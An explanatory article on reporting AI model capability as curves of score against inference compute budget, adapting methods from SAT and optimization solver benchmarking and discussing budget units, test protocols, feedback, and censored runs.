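# Reporting AI capability as curves over compute budgets, with methods from solver benchmarking

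## Why a capability score needs a budget, and what solver benchmarking offers

Developers and outside testers measure an AI model's capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and publish the share of tasks the model completes. That share depends on how much computation the tester lets the model use on each task. Testers often measure this computation in tokens, the fragments of text, each about the size of a short word, that a model reads and writes. Each token takes computation and costs money. A model may fail a task when stopped at one million tokens but complete it when allowed fifty million. In one cybersecurity suite of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, about 8% of the tasks were solved only at ten million tokens or more, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. Yet testers often publish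 scores without stating the limit they used.

People who compare solvers, which are programs that search for solutions to formally stated problems, faced this difficulty decades ago. They began reporting a curve over running time instead of a single number, and much of what they learned also applies to AI.

### What a tester is measuring

Inference compute, which many authors call test-time compute, is the computation a trained model uses while working on a task. Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* distinguishes it from pre-training compute, which goes into building the model. Inference compute mattered little when a model answered each question in one short reply, but current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and testers increasingly run them as agents. An agent issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command until it submits an answer or runs out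 of budget. The scaffold is the software that supplies the tools, the memory and this loop. An attempt is one independent run of an agent on one task, and the budget is the most the agent may spend on that task.

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Developers compare the results with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which company policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* places the model, released in September 2026, at the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Too small a budget matters more here than on an ordinary benchmark, since a model could stay under a threshold only because the testers stopped it early.

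METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, points out that a score alone is good enough where a larger budget would hardly change it. HealthBench, a test of medical answers, seems to be such a case. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), all six models tested on it leveled off within the usual budget. But a score at one budget doesn't show whether a benchmark is of this kind, so the tester has to try at least one other.

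### How solver researchers came to draw curves

The Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether a logical formula can be made true by some choice of true or false for each of its variables. For example, "(p or q) and (not p or r)" is true when p and r are both true. Each such formula is called an instance. A person can try all eight combinations for three variables, but *n* variables have 2ⁿ combinations, and formulas that engineers derive from chip designs can have millions of variables. SAT solvers use clever methods to search these combinations. They finish some huge instances in seconds but are still running on other, much smaller ones days later, so anyone who compares solvers has to set a time limit and stop the runs that reach it. The SAT Competition, the field's regular contest, has commonly allowed 5,000 seconds per instance.

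Counting the instances solved within the time limit has the same defect as an AI benchmark score, because the ranking can depend on the limit. A solver that solves the easy instances right away can lead at ten minutes and trail at ten hours. Average runtime doesn't work either, because the tester knows only that a run that hit the limit would have taken longer, not how long it would have taken.

Randomness made matters worse. Many solvers make random choices as they search, so two runs of one solver on one instance can take very different times. In the late 1990s Carla Gomes, Bart Selman and their co-workers found that these runtimes can have a heavy tail: most runs finish quickly, a few take enormously longer, and those few dominate the average so strongly that it keeps jumping as more runs come in. At about the same time Holger Hoos and Thomas Stützle argued for measuring the whole runtime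 distribution. If *T* is the time a run takes, the distribution gives, for every time *t*,

F(t) = P(T ≤ t),

the probability that a run has finished by *t*. An average hides things that this curve makes plain. When the tail is heavy, for example, it pays to abandon a slow run and start again with fresh random choices, and the shape of the curve helps to decide when. (AI testers face a close relative of this choice when they split a budget between one long attempt and several short ones.)

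For a collection of instances, the same idea gives a plot of the number solved against time. Readers can then look up the count at whatever time limit suits their purpose. Optimization researchers, whose programs return better solutions as they run, also plot solution quality against time. Performance profiles, which compare each solver with the best one on each instance, were developed to meet the same needs.

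### Translating the terms

Most of the vocabulary has a direct counterpart in AI evaluation.

| Solver benchmarking | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Solver with its settings | Agent: a model with its scaffold and settings |
| Instance | Task |
| Run with one random seed | Attempt |
| Runtime | Cost to success: what an attempt had spent when it first solved the task |
| Time limit | Budget, in tokens, money, time or operations |
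| Run that hit the time limit | Censored run: its cost to success lies somewhere above the budget |
| Share of instances solved by time *t* | Capability curve: share of tasks solved, or mean score, at each budget |

METR writes the last of these as a function *s(x)*, the score an agent reaches for an expenditure *x*. There are two simple ways to reduce this function to a single number. The first is to fix the expenditure and report the score, as ordinary benchmarks do. The second is to fix a target score and find the smallest expenditure that reaches it. METR notes that many such measures have analogues in optimization benchmarking, where researchers speak of fixed-cost and fixed-target measures.

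Neither a fixed-budget score nor the price of reaching a target score can replace the curve. A fixed-budget score doesn't show how the agent performs at larger budgets. A price is finite only if the agent can reach the target, and METR sees some reason to think that new models can reach scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached, however much was spent. A falling price for an old target wouldn't show that kind of progress.

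### Where the likeness is weak

The first weakness of the comparison is that some AI answers are hard to check. Anyone can quickly verify a solution to a SAT instance by putting the values into the formula, so the time of success is clear and the solver stops there. Some AI tasks are nearly as easy to check, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether an agent finds the hidden string in a hacking exercise. Medical advice is harder to check, and McFadyen and colleagues relied on a second language model to grade it.

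McFadyen and colleagues' curves also credit an attempt once any of its submissions is right, with up to 999 submissions allowed. When they counted only the first or the last submission in attempts without feedback, solve rates fell on most of the benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models reached a correct answer and then moved away from it. A cost to success that depends on a hidden answer key therefore applies only to users who can recognise a right answer on sight, and for anyone else the curve is too high. Expensive checking also leaves fewer points to plot, because a tester can score fewer of the intermediate states of a long attempt.

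Solver contests and AI evaluations also differ in what they test. A SAT solver is a complete program, and contest organisers run it as submitted. A language model is only one part of an agent, and the prompt and scaffold can change the result a great deal. A cap on the number of turns, or poor handling of a full memory, can flatten a curve that would otherwise have kept rising. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, using OpenAI's own scaffold, which changed two settings. This score measures the model and scaffold together, although OpenAI says the changes do not specifically target that test.

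The budget can also change how an agent approaches a task. METR observes that someone who expects to work for a week goes about a task differently from someone who expects to work for a day, and recommends telling agents their budget. An agent's result one day into a week-long attempt may therefore differ from its result in an attempt planned for one day, though METR says it is unclear how large the effect is in practice. A capability curve shows what a model did with a particular scaffold and prompt, so it gives a lower bound on the model's ability, and a flat stretch does not prove that the model could do no better.

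Leakage is harder to see on the plot. If benchmark tasks or their solutions were in a model's training text, the model can succeed by recall. Solver researchers know a milder version of this problem, in which programmers tune solvers to last year's instances, and contest organisers respond by collecting new ones. OpenAI acknowledged concerns about exposure to historical flaws in ExploitBench, which asks for working attacks on known software flaws, and built a second version from flaws of the preceding three months. Its new model scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the second version, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% and 5.5%. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so these gaps do not measure leakage alone, but they are large enough to make old public tasks a poor guide to new ones. Recall takes little compute, so a leaked task tends to raise the curve at low budgets,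 where leakage looks just like efficiency, and testing at a larger budget will not expose it.

### Brown's case for plotting performance against compute

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who earlier built poker programs, is the best-known recent advocate of such curves in AI. He argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that single-number benchmarks obscure trends in both capability and safety, because longer reasoning, scaffolds and teams of agents all raise scores as they use more compute. He also gave talks on the subject at a workshop in April 2026 and at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

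His example is his own company's release of GPT-5.5. In a podcast interview, No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), he recalls that people were sceptical of the model for a few hours because the published table put it only a few percentage points above GPT-5.4 on some benchmarks. But the older model reasoned for much longer at maximum settings, and he says GPT-5.5 was a substantial improvement at equal reasoning time. Extra compute can also make a model look better than it is. Someone who runs a model five times and keeps the best answer will appear to have built a better one. The gains from retries may have no natural limit. METR quotes an example from Kapoor and colleagues about AlphaCode, an early programming system, whose accuracy rose from near zero to over 15% with a thousand retries and over 30% with a million.

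Brown thinks the usual reply, to let each model run until its score stops rising, was workable for GPT-3, which could do little with extra time. He says well-scaffolded recent models can keep improving for weeks on some benchmarks, which is longer than most testers can wait.

He proposes three changes. First, evaluators should plot performance against compute, measured in tokens, cost or time. Second, benchmarks should account for realistic heavy use and, he told No Priors, should at least set an explicit budget where a plot is impractical. AISI has published a result with such a budget, estimating that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. Third, preparedness frameworks, the policies that contain the capability thresholds, should also allow for high spending. In his lecture slides *RL for LLMs*,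 Brown (2026) says that typical safety evaluations cost under $100, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million. Since nobody can test every model at that level, he wants evaluators to project results beyond the budgets they can afford, though he concedes that there has been little research on how to do this.

Brown has an interest here, since comparing models at equal compute makes the one in his example look better. But McFadyen and colleagues make the same recommendation, and most of them work at AISI, which sells no models. They ask evaluators to report capability as a function of inference compute and to compare generations of models at matched budgets.

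### How common such plots are now

Releases by Anthropic and OpenAI in the second half of 2026 show a partial change. Both companies let users choose an effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons and how many tokens it tends to use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, published by late July, charts performance at each effort setting and compares models at equal cost per task. It reports that Opus 5 beat the best result of the larger Claude Fable 5 on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at just over a third of the cost.

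The headline tables have changed less. OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra give one figure per model and benchmark, with a note that scores are "the maximum at any effort". The announcement does include times for some results, with 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at roughly 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for the previous model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra* reported that OpenAI's launch figures also included estimates of cost per task. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates Claude Fable 5.2 to 9 November. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, again has a grid of single scores, given at each model's highest available effort unless a cell notes otherwise. In one coding row, for example, the new model's score is at "xhigh" effort and the score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is at medium.

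Independent testers report some of what the grids leave out. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists the model's score of 65 on the firm's index alongside a cost of $26.54 and a time of 44.1 minutes per task. The firm ran the earlier Fable 5.1 at all five effort settings. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that output tokens rose elevenfold from the lowest setting to the highest, while the score rose from 58 to 66 on the version of the index then in use. Gaining the last point raised the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76.

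Five such points already make a rough capability curve, but effort level is a poor axis for it because the same label can mean different amounts of token use, even in successive models from one company. At the "max" setting, Fable 5.1 used about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5.

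## Choosing the unit of budget and fixing the test protocol

Instead of effort labels, a tester can use tokens, money, time or arithmetic operations as the unit on the horizontal axis. None of these means exactly the same thing for every system, and each distorts the comparison differently. The best choice depends on what the reader wants to know.

### Counting tokens

Total tokens are everything a model reads and writes during an attempt, including reasoning that the user never sees. Providers report the count, so it is easy to record. For an agent, most of the total is usually rereading, because the scaffold sends the whole conversation back to the model on every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, a hundred turns come to about five million tokens read and at most 100,000 written. The total therefore grows much faster than the number of turns. For SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering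 tasks, McFadyen and colleagues put a cap of 50 turns at about 473,000 tokens and a cap of 250 turns at about 16 million, which is 34 times as many.

Providers reduce the effect of this growth by caching the processed form of text the model has already read and charging less when a later call reuses it. A raw token total ignores the discount, so it makes a long attempt look more expensive than it was. The discounted price, however, can understate the server's work. *Token-as-a-Utility* (Aun, Liew and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common billing unit, cites cache rates of 5% to 10% of the normal input price. In its model of server work, a cached token still takes 64% as much work as a fresh one when the reply runs to 420 tokens, because the server goes back over the stored text for every new token it generates.

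Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, add a smaller distortion. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compared ten tokenizers on the same texts and found that the highest and lowest token counts differed by about 20–50% on most kinds of text and by 100% on emojis and strings of digits. A company can also change its tokenizer between models. Anthropic warned users of Claude Opus 4.7 that the same input could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. Providers' message formatting may add a little more distortion. In the cost log of *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 16% more input tokens than GPT-4.1-mini on the same questions.

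*OckBench* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning efficiency, found smaller differences between tokenizers. The total token counts that several mainstream tokenizers gave for one model's complete answers differed by at most 10%, presumably because long answers average out some of the extremes. On a plot whose budgets run from 100,000 to 50 million tokens, an error of 10% or even 35% barely shifts a curve, but it's large enough to undo a claim that a new model needs 20% fewer tokens than its predecessor.

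Output tokens, the other common count, cover only what the model writes, including its reasoning. They work well for measuring how concisely a model thinks, as OckBench does, but less well for agents, which can read a lot and write little. A high count also doesn't necessarily mean careful thought. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), a version of Grok 4.20 with reasoning switched off wrote 870,000 output tokens on a test where the reasoning version wrote 48,000, probably because the non-reasoning version failed to stop. The study excluded the pair from its averages, but a capability curve should include such runs because a user would have paid for them.

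### Money, time and arithmetic operations

A token from a large model takes far more computation than a token from a small one, so equal token budgets favour large models. Measuring budgets in money makes the two comparable. Money is also the natural unit for asking what a company or an attacker can afford, and it allows a comparison with what a human would charge. But prices are commercial decisions that change, and a price cut moves a whole curve to the left even though the model is the same. *The Reasoning Tax* ties its cost figures to the prices at the time of data collection, and notes that its token ratios don't depend on them. If testers publish separate counts of fresh input, cached input and output tokens, readers can apply any later price list.

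Wall-clock time, the time that passes between start and finish, suits questions with a deadline, such as whether an agent can get through a network before the defenders respond. But it also depends on the hardware, how busy the provider's servers are and how many agents work at once. Solver contests faced the last problem with programs that use several processor cores. *Results and Analysis of SyGuS-Comp'15* (2016) reports a limit of 3,600 seconds of wall-clock time in a contest for programs that write small programs. A solver that kept four cores busy could use 14,400 seconds of CPU time, which is processor time added up over all cores. Similarly, four agents working in parallel can stay within a one-hour limit while using about four times as many tokens as one.

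Studies that set a time limit must also decide which work counts toward it. *Anytime Solver Evaluation with a Normalized Signed Primal Integral* (2026) recommends reporting the number of threads, the class of machine, and whether the budget includes setting up the problem and checking the solution. AI testers must similarly decide whether to count the time an agent spends installing software or waiting for a test to finish.

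Arithmetic operations are the most literal unit of computation. A model with *N* active parameters (those it uses for each token) needs about 2*NT* operations to process *T* tokens, plus an attention term that grows with *T*² in ordinary layers. Operations suit comparisons between open models of known size, and researchers also use them to measure training compute. But the companies behind most leading models don't publish *N*, so outsiders can only estimate it.

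Even an exact count of operations would not give the cost, because servers work in batches and generate the next token for many users in one step. Aun and colleagues write the data a server must move for each output token of a request as

W/n + K(t),

where *W* is the size of the model's weights, *n* is the number of requests in the batch and *K(t)* is the size of the stored text for this request when it is *t* tokens long. The server reads the weights once per step for the whole batch, so a request served alone bears all of *W* and a request in a large batch bears little of it. They put the difference at one to two orders of magnitude.

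No meter can add up over requests, ignore other users' traffic and exactly match the resources used, all at once. Suppose a server handles some identical requests together and then handles the same requests one at a time. A meter that adds up and ignores other traffic gives both workloads the same total, but the second uses more resources. A benchmark should give up the exact match, because a score should not depend on how busy a data centre was that day.

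### What solver researchers count

Solver researchers chose different units for different kinds of program. COCO is a platform for comparing numerical optimizers. Each optimizer searches for the input that minimizes a function it can evaluate but not inspect. In their paper on performance assessment, Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) count function evaluations rather than CPU time, because CPU time also depends on the programming language, the coding style and the machine. A companion paper on procedure, by Hansen, Tušar and colleagues (2016), adds an experiment that measures the time per evaluation, so readers can convert the counts to time if the optimizer's own calculations take up most of it.

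Solvers for logical formulas share no such basic step, so their contests usually measure time, and the choice between CPU time and wall-clock time can decide which solver wins. CHC-COMP is a contest for solvers of constrained Horn clauses, which are logical rules, often about numbers, used in checking software. Its *Competition Report* (2020) describes a track in which a limit of 600 seconds of wall-clock time would have changed the ranking and rewarded a solver called pSally for its parallel computation. It also reports that in some other tracks the ranking hardly changed after 100 seconds of CPU time.

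Like function evaluations, token counts don't depend on the machine or its load, and a tester can convert them into money or time afterwards. However, the compute needed to produce a token differs between models, whereas a function evaluation in COCO is the same operation for every optimizer because COCO supplies the function. Token counts are therefore a good budget axis for comparing protocols on one model, but a weaker one for comparing models of different sizes.

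A weighted count corrects part of this. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) test whether an agent can find a cheap way to process millions of similar items, for instance by training a small model. They charge each call

c = t_in + t_cache/10 + 2·t_out,

where the three terms are fresh input, cached input and output tokens. An attempt that reads 400,000 fresh and 4 million cached tokens and writes 100,000 has a raw total of 4.5 million and a weighted total of 1 million. Each run could spend 5 million weighted tokens and 10 hours.

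The weights make different kinds of token comparable, but not tokens from different models. Under this common cap, the average cost of a run ranged from $0.22 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to $29.02 for Claude Opus 5, partly because the cheaper model often stopped early. On a scale where 0 means uninformative answers and 100% means perfect ones, GLM 5.3 Flash scored 39% at $0.81 a run. Opus 5 scored only slightly higher, at 42%, but cost over 35 times as much. Comparisons across companies should therefore report both tokens and money.

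### Scaffold, memory and the end of the budget

Two testers who agree on the unit and the budget can still draw different curves for the same model, for example because they use different scaffolds. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI says that it can't precisely separate the contributions of scaffold and model to the gains from larger budgets. Using the same scaffold for every model makes them easier to compare, but it may suit some of them badly. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends identical scoring in every case and choosing the rest of the protocol to fit the purpose of the test. To find out what a model can do at its best, the tester may adapt the prompt to each model, but should then record every change and its effect. Under a similar COCO rule, teams describe their tuning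 and state roughly how many settings they tried and how much budget that took.

In a long attempt, the conversation eventually outgrows the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. With context compaction, the scaffold replaces earlier turns with a summary written by the model so that the attempt can continue. Without it, the attempt may end with most of its budget unspent. Compaction also reduces rereading, though a summary can lose a detail that the agent needs later. McFadyen and colleagues triggered compaction at 130,000 tokens in every condition, so their results don't show how much it contributed.

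The tester also decides what happens when the budget runs out. Sonthalia and colleagues told agents their limits and let them check what remained at any time, but 21 of 60 runs still hit the token cap, and eight of those had not delivered the required file of answers. When the team repeated all 21 runs without the cutoff, Opus 5's average score at detecting AI-written text rose from 0.713 to 0.929, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across all 60 runs, though, the number that fell clearly short of the same model's performance when answering items one by one dropped only from 48 to 47. Some of the improvement may come from the second try alone, since a run that went badly by chance will tend to go better when repeated. A hard cutoff that discards unfinished work measures budget management together with skill at the task. That may be what a customer wants to know, but it is a harsher test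 than recording the best answer so far.

### The AISI experiment on submissions, feedback and splitting

In their June 2026 paper, McFadyen and colleagues measured several protocol choices on the same tasks. They took three successive Claude Opus models and three successive GPT-5 models, and ran them on five benchmarks with one scaffold:

- FrontierMath, 12 hard mathematics problems
- TerminalBench, 86 tasks at a computer's command line
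- SWE-Bench Pro, 100 tasks
- HealthBench, 100 of its hard medical conversations
- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), 100 expert-level questions from many fields

Each model made five attempts per task in each of two conditions, which comes to nearly 24,000 attempts. Budgets ran from 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark.

In the no-feedback condition, the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In the oracle condition, it received a verdict on whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, the number of points earned. A fully correct answer ended the attempt. In both conditions, the model could otherwise refine its answer or try something else. To limit loops, a second language model stopped an attempt after three equivalent submissions in a row.

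The table gives averages over the six models. The gains are in percentage points, from the first submission to the highest level reached. The last three columns compare one long attempt with ten short ones with the same total budget.

| Benchmark | Gain from resubmitting | Without feedback | With feedback | One attempt | Ten attempts | Total tokens at which ten overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
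| FrontierMath | 6.4 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| TerminalBench | 10.4 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| HealthBench | 14.2 | 12.7 | 15.7 | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 14.4 | 12.7 | 16.0 | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| HLE | 17.3 | 9.3 | 25.2 | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |

Resubmission helped on every benchmark. Three submissions were enough for 90% of the gain on FrontierMath and HealthBench, while HLE required 12 or 13. These figures don't quite measure what a model would lose if limited to one submission, since a model told about the limit might check its work for longer before submitting.

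The loop detector also affected the curves. Without feedback, it ended more than nine in ten attempts on every benchmark except TerminalBench because the model kept giving the same answer, right or wrong. A larger budget could not have helped those attempts under this protocol.

### When feedback is realistic

Feedback made a statistically clear difference to eventual success only on HLE and SWE-Bench Pro. On HLE, it nearly tripled the gain from resubmitting. On TerminalBench, it mainly helped models improve in fewer submissions. They reached 90% of their gain by the fifth submission with feedback, but needed up to 14 without it.

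COCO also lets an optimizer check whether it has reached the final target, but only to stop a finished run, so the check doesn't change the measured runtime. An AI agent told that its answer is wrong can drop that answer and search elsewhere, so the feedback can change the result as well as the stopping point. McFadyen and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from HLE because an agent could use this feedback to work through the options.

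Giving a model feedback during a test is fair if the eventual user could get the same feedback. McFadyen and colleagues consider feedback most realistic where an outside check already exists, such as running code or verifying a formal proof. An attacker usually knows whether an attack worked, so feedback belongs in many hacking tests, although a failed real attack may alert the defenders and a failed benchmark attempt has no such consequence. SWE-Bench Pro is a middle case, because a programmer can run tests but doesn't have the hidden ones that decide the score.

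The signal is unrealistic on HLE because someone who needs an expert to answer a question has no answer key, so the 25-point gain overstates what that person would get. Even the 9-point gain without feedback is too high, because any correct submission counts. A small pilot study suggests that a second model could pick out the best submission and recover much of the difference on some benchmarks. A tester could include such a selector in the scaffold and count its tokens toward the budget.

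### One long attempt or several short ones

At the full budget, ten attempts scored higher on average than one on all five benchmarks, but the difference was large only on HLE and HealthBench. On FrontierMath it was 2.8 points, which is equivalent to a third of one problem in a set of twelve.

The budgets at which splitting starts to help are more informative. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten attempts overtook one when the total budget was at least 23 million tokens, or 2.3 million per attempt. On HealthBench, 2,300 tokens per attempt were enough. Short attempts at the software tasks run out of tokens before the agent makes useful progress, whereas a model can give a complete medical answer in a few paragraphs and gains more from a fresh start.

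Splitting the budget across attempts also helped newer models less. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten attempts than with one. Splitting the budget for every model therefore tends to make progress between generations look smaller than giving each model a single long attempt does.

The ten-attempt figures are pass@10, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. They depend on somebody being able to recognise the success. Yet the two benchmarks with the largest gains are the only two without an automatic check, and a language model grades them instead. If the grader wrongly accepts a fraction *p* of bad answers, the chance of at least one false success in *k* attempts rises to 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. McFadyen and colleagues compared their grader with two stronger models on HLE and found that it had accepted 1 of 2,186 wrong answers. That error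 rate could add at most about half a point over ten attempts, far less than the observed gain of 19 points.

The HealthBench result is less reliable. Its grader was often off by more than 0.2 on a scale of roughly 0 to 1, about equally often in each direction. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel, which is true of an average but not of pass@10. Pass@10 counts a task as solved if any one of ten attempts passes the threshold score, here 0.38, so a single grade that is too high can be enough. Part of the 28-point gain on HealthBench is therefore probably grading noise.

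### What a report must state

Published results often leave these choices out. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 papers, company announcements, leaderboards and other sources for the benchmarks they studied. They found no token budget in 42, no number of attempts per task in 34 and no rule on submissions in 28. Some of those tests may have had no limit, but a reader can't tell. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency, says consistent practices are only beginning to emerge.

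A reader needs the following to interpret a capability curve or to repeat it:

- **Unit:** what counts towards the budget, with separate totals for fresh input, cached input and output. Costs need the date of the price list, and times need the hardware and the number of agents running in parallel.
- **Budget:** its size, whether it applies to one attempt or to all attempts on a task, whether the agent knew it, and what happened to unfinished work at the limit.
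- **System:** the model version, effort setting, scaffold, tools and compaction rule.
- **Other limits:** turn caps, timeouts and any rule that stops repetitive attempts.
- **Submissions:** how many the agent could make, what it learned after each one, and which one counted.
- **Attempts:** how many per task, how they shared the budget, and how the tester combined their results.
- **Tuning:** which settings the tester tried beforehand, on which tasks, and at what cost.

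## Running the evaluation and recording cost to success

A tester needs results at many budgets, but running a separate test at each one would take a lot of compute. The tester can usually get all these results from one long attempt, by running it at the largest budget available, logging the token count at every submission, and working out the results for smaller budgets afterwards. For example, an agent that first solves a task after 3 million tokens would have failed under a limit of 1 million and passed under any limit of 3 million or more.

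### One attempt for every smaller budget

McFadyen and colleagues draw their curves this way. For attempt *i*, let sᵢ be its credited score, which on a pass-or-fail task is 1 if any submission was right and 0 otherwise. Let κᵢ be the number of tokens the attempt had used when it first reached that score. The result at a budget of *t* tokens is then

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t),

where 1(κᵢ ≤ t) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. On a plot this is a single step, from zero up to sᵢ. The curve for a whole benchmark is the mean of the steps over all *N* attempts:

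S(t) = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ(t).

An attempt that never succeeds adds nothing to the sum but still counts in *N*.

In this invented example, models A and B each attempt the same ten tasks once, with a budget of 50 million tokens per attempt. The table gives the cost to success in millions of tokens, and ">50" marks an attempt that reached the budget without solving the task.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
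|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | >50 | >50 | >50 | >50 |
| Model B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 20 | 40 | >50 |

At a budget of 1 million tokens, A has solved five tasks and B three, so S is 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. Both values come from the recorded costs to success, without a separate test at 1 million. If each attempt ends at its first success, B's ten attempts use 135 million tokens. Separate tests of B at 1, 5, 10 and 50 million would have used about 229 million, assuming the same costs to success each time.

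Ending an attempt at its first correct submission can't change S(t), but it prevents the tester from learning whether the agent would later have replaced the right answer with a wrong one. The points on the curve also come from the same attempts, so one lucky early success raises the curve at every later budget. And because S(t) can never fall, it can't reveal harm from working too long.

With graded scores, the formula gives no credit until an attempt reaches its best score, so an attempt that scores 0.3 after 10,000 tokens and 0.5 after a million counts as zero at 100,000. It is better to plot the best score submitted so far. COCO, a platform for comparing numerical optimizers, gets the same information by setting many quality targets and recording when a single run reaches each one. Hansen and colleagues use 51 targets per problem in one example.

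Some models submit nothing until they have finished reasoning. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) handles this by cutting off a finished reasoning trace at fixed checkpoints, such as every 100 tokens from 200 to 1,600, and scoring the answer the model gives from each one. It then averages these scores over several traces per question. The tokens in the forced answer must be counted too. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) reports that when models were stopped suddenly, they often kept reasoning inside the answer, which hid some of the compute they used.

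### When a long attempt cut short differs from a short one

The shortcut assumes that an agent's first million tokens would be the same whether its budget was 1 million or 50 million. Computer scientists who build systems with deadlines have terms for this. *Composing Real-Time Systems* (Russell and Zilberstein, 1991) distinguishes interruptible algorithms, which can stop at any moment and return their best answer so far, from contract algorithms. A contract algorithm also gives better results with more time, but its running time must be set when it starts, according to *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* (Zilberstein et al.). If stopped early, it may have nothing useful to return.

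An agent may or may not adjust its behavior to its budget. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) gave a standard agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro a budget of either 30 or 100 tool calls. The agent averaged 13.77 searches with the smaller budget and 14.24 with the larger one, and its accuracy barely changed. When the budget affects an agent's behavior this little, the start of a long attempt reasonably approximates a short one.

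Newer systems can take the budget into account. Anthropic's *Task budgets* documents a test feature that shows several Claude models a running countdown of their remaining tokens so they can pace themselves. If the declared budget is clearly too small, the model may refuse the task, reduce its scope or stop early with a partial result. A tester who declares 50 million tokens and reads off the result at 1 million has therefore not measured what the model would do with a declared budget of 1 million. The countdown also counts each token only once, while a total-token budget counts the conversation again on every turn, so the two limits aren't interchangeable.

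An agent that knows its budget may still use it badly. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading agents to predict, as they worked, how much more of their budget they would need. An agent's strength was only weakly correlated with its awareness of its budget (about 0.35). A warning partway through can even reduce accuracy. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, some models told to speed up on hard problems abandoned their reasoning almost at once, and accuracy fell by up to 30%.

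Training can teach a model to keep to a token budget even when the tester doesn't mention one. *Budget Internalization* (2026) studies small models after reinforcement learning under a fixed token limit. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the original Qwen3.5-4B hit an 8,000-token limit before finishing in 95% of its responses, compared with about 1% for a version trained with a 4,000-token limit. First-success logging still works for such a model if the tester doesn't mention the budget, because the model's behaviour doesn't depend on the test's limit. But its curve may flatten near the training limit, and a reader could mistake early stopping for a lack of ability.

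Each budget needs separate runs if the agent is told its budget, or if the budget determines how often the scaffold summarises or how many helpers it starts. Each effort setting also needs separate runs and its own curve, because the setting affects the model's reasoning from the first token onward.

Separate runs at each budget need not use much more compute than a single run at the largest budget, if the budgets are spaced widely. Russell and Zilberstein made a contract algorithm interruptible by running it for 1 second, then 2, then 4, and so on, keeping the latest finished answer. Whenever the interruption comes, the last finished run had at least about a quarter of the elapsed time. In an evaluation, runs at 50 million tokens, 25 million, 12.5 million and so on use less than 100 million tokens in total, under twice as many as the largest run alone. Hansen and colleagues suggest roughly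 threefold steps for repeated experiments (3, 10, 30, 100), in which case the smaller runs add less than half the compute of the largest.

A check that uses less compute is to rerun a random sample of tasks at one small declared budget and compare the results with the long attempts cut off at the same point. If the two agree within sampling error, evaluators can use the long attempts for the rest of the curve.

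### What an attempt that hit the limit reveals

Model A's attempt at task 7 is a censored run: it used 50 million tokens without success. If *T* is the cost to success and *C* the point where the tester stopped, the log contains

min(T, C), together with a note of whether T ≤ C.

Dropping the censored attempts throws away the most expensive tasks. The average cost of A's six successes is 0.65 million tokens, while the average for B's nine is 9.4 million. A looks about fourteen times cheaper, largely because it failed on the tasks that cost B the most. Entering each censored attempt at 50 million gives a lower bound on the true average, and now A comes to 20.4 million and B to 13.5 million. (PAR-2, a common score in solver contests, enters such attempts at twice the budget instead.)

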